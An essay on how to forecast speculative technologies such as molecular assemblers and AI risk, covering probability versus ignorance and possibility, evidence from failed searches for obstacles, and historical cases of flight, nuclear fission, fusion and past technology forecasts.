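In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at Metaculus argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Numbers also let people compare how they would respond to new evidence. In the reply's example, a sceptic gives extinction by AI a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If that attack happened, the sceptic would raise the chance of extinction to 1 in 1,000.

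These figures are inconsistent. The attack alone contributes 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. This error helps the argument for giving numbers, because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

The reply also cites Metaculus forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% about two weeks before it began, when some commentators were still ruling it out. This is good evidence that a crowd can forecast an event with no obvious reference class. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works well in geopolitics, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so the example does little to show that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

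### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability can hide how much evidence lies behind it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads after a hundred flips with a pundit who knows almost nothing about two obscure teams that have never met and gives one a 50% chance of beating the other.

A Bayesian can express the difference by saying how far new evidence would move each estimate. Suppose 50 of the hundred flips were heads. By Laplace's rule, five more heads in a row would raise the statistician's estimate only to 52%, while five straight wins for one team would raise the pundit's to 86%.

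Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting the ignorance directly. He asks how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star on the next roll if the reader has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

The reader has seen three sides of the die, one with a star and two without. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour of rolling a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. At most four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If the unseen sides have stars as often as the seen ones, the probability is 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ only because the reader has not seen the other three sides.

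Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn uses the method to reinterpret a study in which one group gave extinction by AI a 0.1% chance and another gave it 25%. He shows that the groups could have had the same Belief and differed only in how strong they thought the evidence against extinction was.

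The same can happen with the claim that people will build an assembler from an AI system's design by 2050. Experimenters have placed a few carbon atoms, which is very little evidence that anyone will finish the machine, so let C be 0.001. The evidence against includes the small number of researchers and the slow progress since 1992. One analyst might set N at 0.499 and leave 0.5 for ignorance, because nobody knows whether the hardest steps are feasible or how much AI will speed up the work. Another might think the slow progress is much weaker evidence, because hardly anyone tried, and set N at 0.049, leaving 0.95 for ignorance.

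| Case | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen sides | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Extinction, sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Extinction, concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |
| Assembler, slow progress counts heavily | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| Assembler, slow progress counts little | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.95 | 2% | 95% |

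The two analysts' probabilities differ tenfold, and the triplets usefully show that the analysts should be arguing about what slow progress means. But Lohn gets the numbers for the die by counting its sides, and an analyst can't get numbers for the assembler that way. The analyst has to invent two numbers instead of one, and Lohn concedes that both are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

The probability formula is also very sensitive to how the unknown part is divided when ignorance is large. It divides that part between "for" and "against" in the same proportion as the known part, but someone could just as easily divide it equally. This would change the probability of a star only from 33% to 42%, but would raise the first analyst's probability of an assembler from 0.2% to 25%.

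A further problem is that the result of combining experts' assessments depends on how the uncommitted part of each assessment is treated and on which rule combines them. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the weight on agreement that there will be one is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, the weight on agreement that there won't be is 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming.

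Planners should be especially careful with Plausibility. A newly imagined machine that nobody has investigated has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and a Plausibility of 1, so anyone who treated Plausibility as a probability would worry most about the least-studied ideas. Lohn's practical advice, which is safer than his arithmetic, is that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

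### Possibilities without probabilities

Some philosophers of climate science go further and argue that scientists should often report possibilities instead of probabilities, a position called possibilism. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) argues that this requires distinguishing several types of possibility. A possibility is verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and falsified if someone has shown that it is not. Verifying a possibility does not mean showing that it will come true, as Betz (2016) points out in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*. People have merely articulated other possibilities, which nobody has shown to be possible or impossible, according to a summary by the climate scientist Judith Curry (2019).

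The faster-than-light ship is a falsified possibility under current physics. The assembler is a merely articulated one, because GiveWell found no generally accepted proof or refutation of it. Betz thinks all three types of possibility matter to policy, so he would not ignore the assembler just because it is merely articulated.

In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav counts a claim as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures how the relevant part of the world works. To establish this, scientists have to show that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring the outcome about. Katzav thinks Betz's test for a verified possibility is too strict, because nobody can check a climate prediction against everything that scientists know. But accepting whatever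 nobody has ruled out would be too lax. A six-year-old may be unable to rule out that the child next door has hacked a computer that was switched off, but only because six-year-olds know so little about computers.

Katzav's example is the idea that carbon dioxide from human activity will delay the next ice age. In the 1970s and 1980s, no feasible research could have refuted it, but the available models were so crude that specific predictions were close to guesswork. He thinks scientists established the possibility only when models that represented the whole climate system roughly but realistically began to show such delays.

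A similar test for an assembler is whether something like today's tools and chemistry could lead to one. Drexler's calculations cover the finished machine and the carbon experiments cover one early operation, but neither shows that the steps in between would work. The assembler therefore probably fails Katzav's test for now.

Katzav denies that a low probability adequately represents such cases. A low probability of a supervolcano eruption by 2100 reflects knowledge that these eruptions are rare. Scientists don't yet know whether collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica could raise sea levels substantially by then, and the evidence is limited and conflicting. Giving both events the same low probability would conceal this difference. Katzav would call the ice-cliff scenario a partial possibility, which may deserve research before anyone acts on it.

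In the mathematical version of this approach, each outcome has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and a set of outcomes is only as possible as its most possible member. If five routes to an assembler each have a degree of 0.1, their combined degree is still 0.1. If each route instead had an independent 10% probability of working, the probability that at least one works would be 41%, as calculated earlier. The cautious rule makes sense if the routes may share a hidden flaw, but it ignores good evidence if they are independent.

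In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) objects that possibilism discards too much of what scientists know. Probabilities may overstate that knowledge, but a list of possibilities leaves out which outcomes are likelier. Scientists also use climate models to estimate how much of past warming greenhouse gases caused. Dethier argues that a consistent possibilist could conclude from such studies only that people might have contributed to the warming.

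He accepts that possibilities may sometimes be suitable for policy advice, but compares them with rounding, which should come at the end of a calculation. He also thinks possibilities work badly for unlikely extremes, which are often what planners most need to know about. Even if climate models behaved like random draws from the true range of outcomes, it would take fourteen to have an even chance of including an outcome with a probability of 5% or less. Scientists who use probabilities can extend the curve beyond the models' results and correct for known biases.

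Katzav accepts the use of simplified models, but replies that scientists often can't tell what a model's successes and failures imply for its other predictions, because the models are their main tool for working this out. Around 2010, for example, the leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation in this century only if scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw affected the predictions, and fitting a smooth curve to the results would not have corrected the flaw.

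This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities from a flawed set of models, but it doesn't show that planners can manage without any probabilities. In early 2022, nobody had ruled out an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 or one designing a working assembler by then. Anyone dividing a budget between the two needed to know that the first was far more likely. Katzav would let scientists rank possibilities as more or less remote, which helps, but planners can't work out from a ranking alone how much to spend on each.

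Some climate scientists work without probabilities. In a chapter of Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues' *Modeling the Possible* (2025), the philosopher Joe Roussos describes "storylines", physically plausible accounts of how climate change contributed to a particular flood or heatwave. Advocates say storylines are more than mere possibilities because they rely on the well-understood effects of heat rather than on uncertain changes in the winds. They also hope that a vivid story will persuade people to prepare. This approach seems reasonable for a flood that has already happened, but less so for an AI system that nobody has built.

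### Whether acting reveals a probability

A Bayesian can reply that people who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and their actions reveal one. Suppose a planner declines to spend $1 million on preparations that would save $1 billion if someone builds an assembler by 2050. If only the money matters, the planner acts as though the probability is below 1 in 1,000. If the same planner would spend $10,000 for the same saving, they act as though it is above 1 in 100,000.

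These two choices reveal only a range of probabilities. The Bayesian can get a single number only if the planner has consistent preferences about every possible bet. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences follow certain rules will act as though they had exactly one probability for each event. The argument for a single number therefore depends on whether a reasonable person has to follow those rules.

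Daniel Ellsberg gave a famous reason for doubt in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. People who prefer the first urn when red wins must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second, and if they also prefer it when black wins, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

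Some Bayesians think this preference is a mistake, while others see it as a sensible response to missing information. Either way, the example shows that people can make definite choices without having a single probability in mind.

Imprecise probabilities allow for this. The forecaster keeps every probability that the evidence reasonably supports and reports the lowest and highest. Dethier counts this as a form of the probabilistic approach, so his objections to possibilism don't apply to it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an assembler by 2050 between 0.04% and 0.4%, and a ticket pays $1 million if there is one by then. The forecaster would buy the ticket for up to $400 and sell it for $4,000 or more. At prices in between, they could reasonably refuse to buy or sell. If they were forced to choose, that wouldn't show they had a more exact opinion.

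A forecaster updates the range by applying Bayes' rule to each end. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise this range to between about 0.4% and 3.9%. But a forecaster who allows every prior between 0 and 1 will learn nothing, because any finite amount of evidence leaves the range as wide as before. Betz suspects that if scientists varied their priors systematically, imprecise climate forecasts would have the same problem and be little more informative than a list of possibilities. Katzav adds that when evidence is very poor, as with the ice cliffs, nobody can justify a useful upper limit.

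A forecaster who gives a range should therefore explain how they chose both ends. The limits of 0.04% and 0.4%, for example, come from reference classes, on the assumption that AI systems don't take over much of the research.

Even a wide range of probabilities can settle a practical question. If preparations would be worthwhile only above 1%, a planner who accepts these limits should not make them. If a cheap study would be worthwhile at 1 in 10,000, the planner should pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for AI risk: policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high. This is a fair addition, because a policy chosen only for the bottom of the range could be badly inadequate at the top. If the threshold for action falls inside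 the range, the exact probability matters, and the planner needs evidence that can narrow the range.

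## How much a failed search for obstacles should count

Supporters of a speculative machine often say that nobody has found a reason it couldn't work, and critics answer that hardly anyone has looked. Both can be right. A short calculation shows how much a failed search should change a forecast.

### The value of finding nothing

An obstacle here means a fact of physics, engineering or resources that would prevent people from achieving a capability in the period in question. Let q be the probability that there is an obstacle, before anyone looks for one. Let d be the search's detection power, the probability that it would find an obstacle if there was one. A search can find nothing because the searchers missed an obstacle, which has a probability of q(1 − d), or because there is no obstacle, which has a probability of 1 − q. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of an obstacle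 is therefore

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

If the prior probability of an obstacle, q, is 0.5, a cursory search that finds nothing, with a detection power of 0.1, lowers it only to 47%. A thorough search that finds nothing, with a detection power of 0.9, lowers it to 9%.

If a search would find an existing obstacle with probability d, finding none gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − d) in favour of there being no obstacle. This is 1.1 for the cursory look and 10 for the thorough one. These ratios are upper limits because searchers sometimes report obstacles that don't exist. If they do so with probability f when there is no obstacle, the ratio falls to (1 − f)/(1 − d).

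The forecast is the probability that there is no obstacle multiplied by the chance that people would then succeed by the date. The table uses an assumed chance of 10% for that success, so the forecast before any search is 5% for someone who starts with a 50% chance of an obstacle and 1% for someone who starts with 90%.

| Detection power | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an obstacle, from 50% | Forecast | Chance of an obstacle, from 90% | Forecast |
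|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 47% | 5.3% | 89% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 6.7% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% | 9.1% | 47% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% | 9.9% | 8% | 9.2% |

Even a perfect search that finds no obstacle multiplies the forecast by at most 1/(1 − q), which is 2 for the first person and 10 for the second, so neither forecast can rise above 10%. Finding nothing raises the forecast most for people who had good reason to expect an obstacle.

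Many searches cover only part of the question. Suppose the 50% chance of an obstacle comes from a 20% chance of a physical obstacle and an independent 37.5% chance of an engineering one. A perfect review of the physics would catch only the physical obstacles, so its detection power for obstacles of any kind is 40% (20% divided by 50%). If it finds nothing, the 37.5% chance of an engineering obstacle remains.

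### When absence of evidence is evidence

Someone who says that a drug is safe because large trials found no side effects is usually reasoning well, because the trials would probably have revealed a common side effect. This reasoning is similar to the argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy. A typical textbook example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't, which is a weak argument because nobody has a test that would reveal the absence of ghosts. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) gave a similar account of other supposed fallacies, whose strength also depends on their content.

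In the extreme case, people would certainly know about an obstacle if there was one. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* calls this condition the epistemic closure principle, and it corresponds to a detection power of 1. Forecasters hardly ever have that, so they need to estimate how far below 1 their detection power is.

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses fossils to examine how much a failed search should count. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures once lived, but very few animals leave fossils. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is therefore only very weak evidence against a shared ancestor. He also discusses fishing, where the standard example is a net that lets small fish through. An empty net is good evidence that the lake has few big fish, but no evidence about small ones. A search for obstacles can similarly be good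 at finding one kind and useless for finding another.

### What raises detection power

A specific design raises detection power because it gives critics something to check. Critics who want the machine to fail are also more likely to find a flaw, because they keep looking after a friendly expert would have stopped.

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose two of them examine a design independently. One finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four flaws on both lists. The first reviewer caught four of the second reviewer's eight, which suggests that the first reviewer catches about half of all the flaws. The design would then have about 20 flaws, and the two reviewers together would have missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws may be hard for anyone to see. If both reviewers learned the same incomplete theory, neither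 will find a problem that lies outside it.

A partial prototype can expose such problems even if the theory is incomplete, because its parts are real. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested a molecular tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms. They pressed the carbon against bare silicon, where it formed a new bond, and then pulled the tool away. The calculated strengths of the old and new bonds differed by less than 1%, so the team could not reliably predict which would break. In 197 trials at one kind of site, the tool left its carbon on the surface 107 times. In many other trials, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

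The team then designed another tool for removing silicon, with carbon in place of a germanium atom in its core and with shorter legs. It removed silicon in all 163 trials, 63 at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin.

This is also a search that found nothing, and its chance of detecting a problem depends on how often the tool fails. If the tool failed 10% of the time, at least one of the 163 trials would almost certainly have failed. If it failed 1% of the time, there was an 81% chance of at least one failure. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance was only 1.6%. But that rate would matter a great deal in a machine that performed a million operations, because the machine would make about a hundred mistakes.

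Engineering obstacles often appear only when people start building, because many of them come from small differences that no calculation can settle, rare failures that matter only after many repetitions, or parts that work separately but interfere with each other. Developers of an Olympiad AI can look for such problems by running it on past exam papers, which takes days and costs little. Nobody can yet test most parts of an assembler, so its obstacles are much more likely to remain hidden.

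### Powered flight before 1903

When the inventor Hiram Maxim began experimenting in aeronautics, few people believed that a large heavier-than-air machine would ever lift itself off the ground. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave the sceptics a mathematical argument. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, which puts larger machines at a disadvantage. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

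The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show where the limit lies. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. This takes more power per pound of weight, but Newcomb gave no figures showing that engines couldn't supply it for a machine carrying a person. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had already flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for over half a mile in 1896, five years before Newcomb wrote about insects.

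Newcomb also thought a machine that carried a man would need a new metal or a new force. He wanted a sheet of metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium is roughly light enough, but a sheet that thin bends easily. This was an obstacle to one kind of wing, and the Wright brothers built another kind by stretching cloth over a wooden frame and bracing it with wires.

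Engine weight was a more serious concern. In *The Dominion of the Air*, Bacon reports that Maxim thought an engine would have to produce at least as much power for its weight as a bird. Maxim calculated that a goose carries about 150 pounds per horsepower and an albatross about 250. By 1901, petrol engines were improving quickly. Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize that year by flying a petrol-driven airship three and a half miles and back in half an hour, according to an article reproduced by Today in Science History. The Wrights' 12-horsepower engine of 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Their whole aircraft, with its pilot, weighed a little over 60 pounds per horsepower, so it had more than twice as much power for its weight as a goose by Maxim's figures.

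On 22 October 1903 Newcomb raised another difficulty, asking how a flying machine could ever stop if it stays up only by moving. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes his belief that no inventor had yet worked out an answer even on paper. But glider pilots had been landing since the early 1890s, and the Wrights had made hundreds of glides in 1902. The Wrights flew under power eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared.

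In 1901 the biggest remaining problem was probably control. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot, had died in a crash in 1896, and the Wrights spent much of their effort on keeping their gliders balanced. Newcomb warned of several obstacles that turned out not to be real, but he did not discuss control in his article.

A critic's verdict of "impossible" should therefore count for less the more often such critics reject machines that turn out to be feasible. If a critic like Newcomb rejects 90% of infeasible machines and 60% of feasible ones, his rejection has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of an obstacle. The gliders, models and engines that anyone could have examined by 1903 were much better evidence.

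### The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Nobody then knew of a reaction that would provide such energy. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that Rutherford was speaking of the means and knowledge then available, a qualification people usually leave out, and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

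That September, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could release four, and so on. He still needed an element that behaved this way. A colleague recalled, in an account recorded by Web of Stories, that Szilard had hopes for beryllium, which has one very loosely bound neutron, but his experiments on it failed. Indium behaved strangely under neutron bombardment, but further work found an ordinary explanation. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work.

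The same reasoning applies to Szilard, although he was looking for a route rather than an obstacle. His failure was strong evidence against a chain reaction only if his search would probably have found a suitable element if one existed. He had tested only a few elements, and uranium was not one of them. Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but thought he had made new heavy elements. The month Szilard gave up, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium.

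Szilard heard about nuclear fission in January 1939 and withdrew his letter to the Admiralty. The pieces of a split nucleus had too many neutrons for their charge, so he expected some to escape. He wanted physicists to keep this secret from Germany, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published by If Anyone Builds It for the debate about AI risk, retells what happened. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it, and that he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying.

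By Szilard's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Rabi objected to the word "remote", not to the figure of 10%. Whether a possibility is remote depends on what is at stake as well as on its probability.

Fermi had reasons to doubt that a chain reaction was possible. He later explained that a slightly higher or lower probability of releasing neutrons might have decided the question. According to the official American history of the project, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, neutrons could escape from the material, or uranium or impurities could absorb them without splitting. If these losses were too great, the reaction would die out, and in January 1939 nobody had measured the losses.

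Even so, 10% was probably too low. Physicists could try several substances for slowing the neutrons, and if none worked with natural uranium, engineers might separate out the rare form that splits most easily. A single success can't prove that Fermi's number was wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

The cheapest test of whether a nuclear chain reaction was feasible took one afternoon and $2,000, which Szilard borrowed to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from split uranium. If this result was certain given that a chain reaction was feasible, and had a 40% chance otherwise, it would have raised Fermi's 10% estimate to about 22%. That leaves plenty of doubt, but the experiment had ruled out the possibility that splitting uranium released no neutrons, which would have made a chain reaction impossible.

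The next obstacle was real. Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson thought their measurements showed that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a reaction. Then George Placzek, a visiting physicist, explained that the water would absorb too many neutrons, and that using less water would make the uranium absorb more of them. With a specific design to examine, he had found a problem that three very able experimenters had missed. Szilard's calculations in July suggested that graphite was promising instead. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite and rejected it, probably because his sample was impure, so the German programme turned to scarce heavy water.

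Fermi's team achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, eight years after Szilard invented it, according to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. Other parts of the project were still uncertain. Weeks earlier, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, British scientists had seriously questioned whether anyone could get plutonium from such a reactor. In 1944 the first large production reactor shut down about a day after starting because it was making xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The physicists had not foreseen this, but the engineers had left room for extra fuel, and adding it solved the problem.

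### Molecular assemblers, from 2001 to now

In 2001, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley named two obstacles to Drexler's assembler. Controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space around those atoms. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to one might not come off.

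*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that his machines had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule would hold one another in place, as they do when enzymes and ribosomes work. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that no chemistry done in water can make silicon or steel. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms would do the job of the liquid. Smalley still thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

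Drexler and Smalley also both argued from ignorance. Drexler suggested that Smalley's attack on a design nobody had proposed might lead people to suspect there was no valid criticism. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler implicitly agreed the idea couldn't work. The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, on the grounds that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in detail.

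Those twelve years were weak evidence because few experts had looked closely. The physicist Philip Moriarty wrote a detailed critique of Robert Freitas's scheme for the first steps toward molecular manufacturing. A reader of the blog Soft Machines, who had spent days studying the subject, called it the first solid technical criticism they had seen. Moriarty's correspondence with Chris Phoenix, a supporter of molecular manufacturing, ran to 56 pages. Freitas had made this scrutiny possible by proposing particular reactions that a hostile expert could test.

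Drexler had a better case against Smalley's claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but none who would endorse this claim. Chemists could easily have judged the claim, so their silence is stronger evidence, although Drexler was hardly a neutral judge of that silence.

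In 2006 the National Research Council committee that compared Drexler's work with early studies of rockets also found the feasibility of his machines hard to evaluate, because many of the key ideas had yet to be demonstrated. It accepted that one could calculate error rates, speeds and efficiencies, but did not think anyone could reliably predict what engineers would eventually achieve. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning silicon at the scale of single atoms, but estimated that industry would take about 40 years to do it if manufacturers kept halving their smallest features every five years. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. This was good advice, because more review on paper would probably have missed any obstacle that existed.

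The 2026 experiments answered part of Smalley's objection. The sticky tool was a real problem in Blue and colleagues' trials on bare silicon, where it released its carbon only about half the time. Cowie and colleagues got around this with the same kind of tool by preparing the surface: they covered the silicon with hydrogen, then uncovered two reactive spots where they wanted the carbon to go. Their success rate for a single pair was 93%. Across 351 attempts at various structures, the most common identified mistake was removing a nearby hydrogen atom, which happened nine times.

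Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a publication about preserving people at low temperatures for later revival, concludes that the results strongly support Drexler on the central point. The publication has an interest in the answer, because its readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies. But the conclusion seems right in a limited sense, since mechanical positioning can control some reactions without water or enzymes. Smalley's prediction that the list of such reactions would be very short could still prove right, because the published operations mostly remove hydrogen or silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms. One company, CBN Nano Technologies, did all this work, and other laboratories have yet to repeat it.

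AI systems have begun to run a simpler kind of experiment. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI that moves individual molecules. Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* reported that it arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper, which took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours. The AI learned how to push the molecules from its own attempts, although a person sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. People chose the pattern, and the AI slid molecules across a surface rather than bonding them into a solid object.

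Speed alone is still a large obstacle. Each move took about a minute, and at that rate an object with a million parts would take nearly two years even if nothing went wrong. An assembler would also need to reload its tools, correct its own mistakes and run many operations at once. Nobody has built a prototype that could show whether these functions work together. The search for obstacles is therefore now fairly good for single reactions but still poor for the whole machine.

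### Fusion power

Physicists have known since the 1930s that the Sun gets its energy by fusing light nuclei, and the first hydrogen bomb released fusion energy on Earth in 1952. Since then, few people have doubted that the laws of physics allow it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. At about the same time, the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a reactor to produce more energy than it consumes.

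None of this showed how hard the fuel would be to confine. At the required temperatures it becomes plasma, a gas of charged particles that a magnetic field can hold away from the walls. In the early machines, the plasma twisted, broke up and leaked heat much faster than experimenters had hoped. Theorists had predicted some of these instabilities, but learning to manage them took decades of experiments on larger machines.

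The machines did improve. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel capsule after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2024 the ITER project, which is building an international reactor in France, postponed its main fuel experiments from 2035 to 2039. By late 2026, 71 years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion power station was supplying electricity to a grid.

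Someone in 1955 could reasonably have given a 95% chance that there was no physical obstacle to fusion power. If they also gave a 10% chance of a working power station by 1975 in that case, their forecast should have been 9.5%. Bhabha's confidence about the physics was justified, but it was little help in estimating the second probability, because most of the obstacles were in engineering that nobody had yet tried.

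### Which predictions people remember

Flight and the chain reaction are famous partly because eminent people doubted them. Collections of such stories make experts look almost always wrong when they call something impossible. Smalley himself once said that scientists who say something is impossible are probably wrong, and Drexler quoted this back to him at the end of his first letter.

The stories can't support that conclusion because people remember mistakes much more readily than correct rejections. Suppose experts are right 95% of the time when they call something impossible. If people remember half of the mistakes and 1% of the correct verdicts, then 72% of the verdicts they remember will be mistakes, even though only 5% of all the verdicts were.

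Newcomb understood this problem. He expected readers to answer him with a list of philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible, and he offered a counterexample. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to find out whether explosions in the sky could make it rain. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, but the scientists were right. Hardly anyone now remembers them, while Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's mistake within a few years of the first powered flights. People also still share *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, the newspaper editorial that mocked Langley's failed launch in October 1903, because the Wrights flew ten weeks later.

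Newcomb's main point was that past wonders do not show that nothing is impossible, especially when people have sought a particular wonder for centuries without success. This reasoning was sound, even though he was wrong about aeroplanes. He noted that nobody a hundred years earlier would have thought to predict most of the great inventions of the nineteenth century.

People also forget optimistic forecasts that fail. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. In 2026 the best experiments joined four carbon atoms in a chain. Many people will repeat Smalley's prediction as a warning if assemblers arrive next decade, but few will repeat Kurzweil's if they never arrive.

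The four cases above show how obstacles come to light. They weren't chosen at random, though, so they don't show how often a machine with no known obstacle gets built. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a list of predictions recorded before the outcomes were known, including all the uninteresting ones.

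## How much a record of steady improvement should count

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred inventions they considered very likely by 2000. They expected computers to be used in businesses everywhere and satellites to broadcast directly to people's homes, but also human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Because they wrote the list in advance, later researchers could count its failures as well as its successes.

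For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of eight experts grade every forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that about 45% of them earned an average grade of "okay" or better. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so. Falling prices also let more people experiment with computers, and their work helped keep the trend going.

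Albright's results give some reason to trust a steady trend, but only one of the nine groups of forecasts did well, and it may have done well for other reasons. Some of the forecasts in that group were also easy, since many companies already owned computers in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident about the list as a whole. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each invention, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They described a second list of 25 less likely inventions as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the inventions on the main list above 83%.

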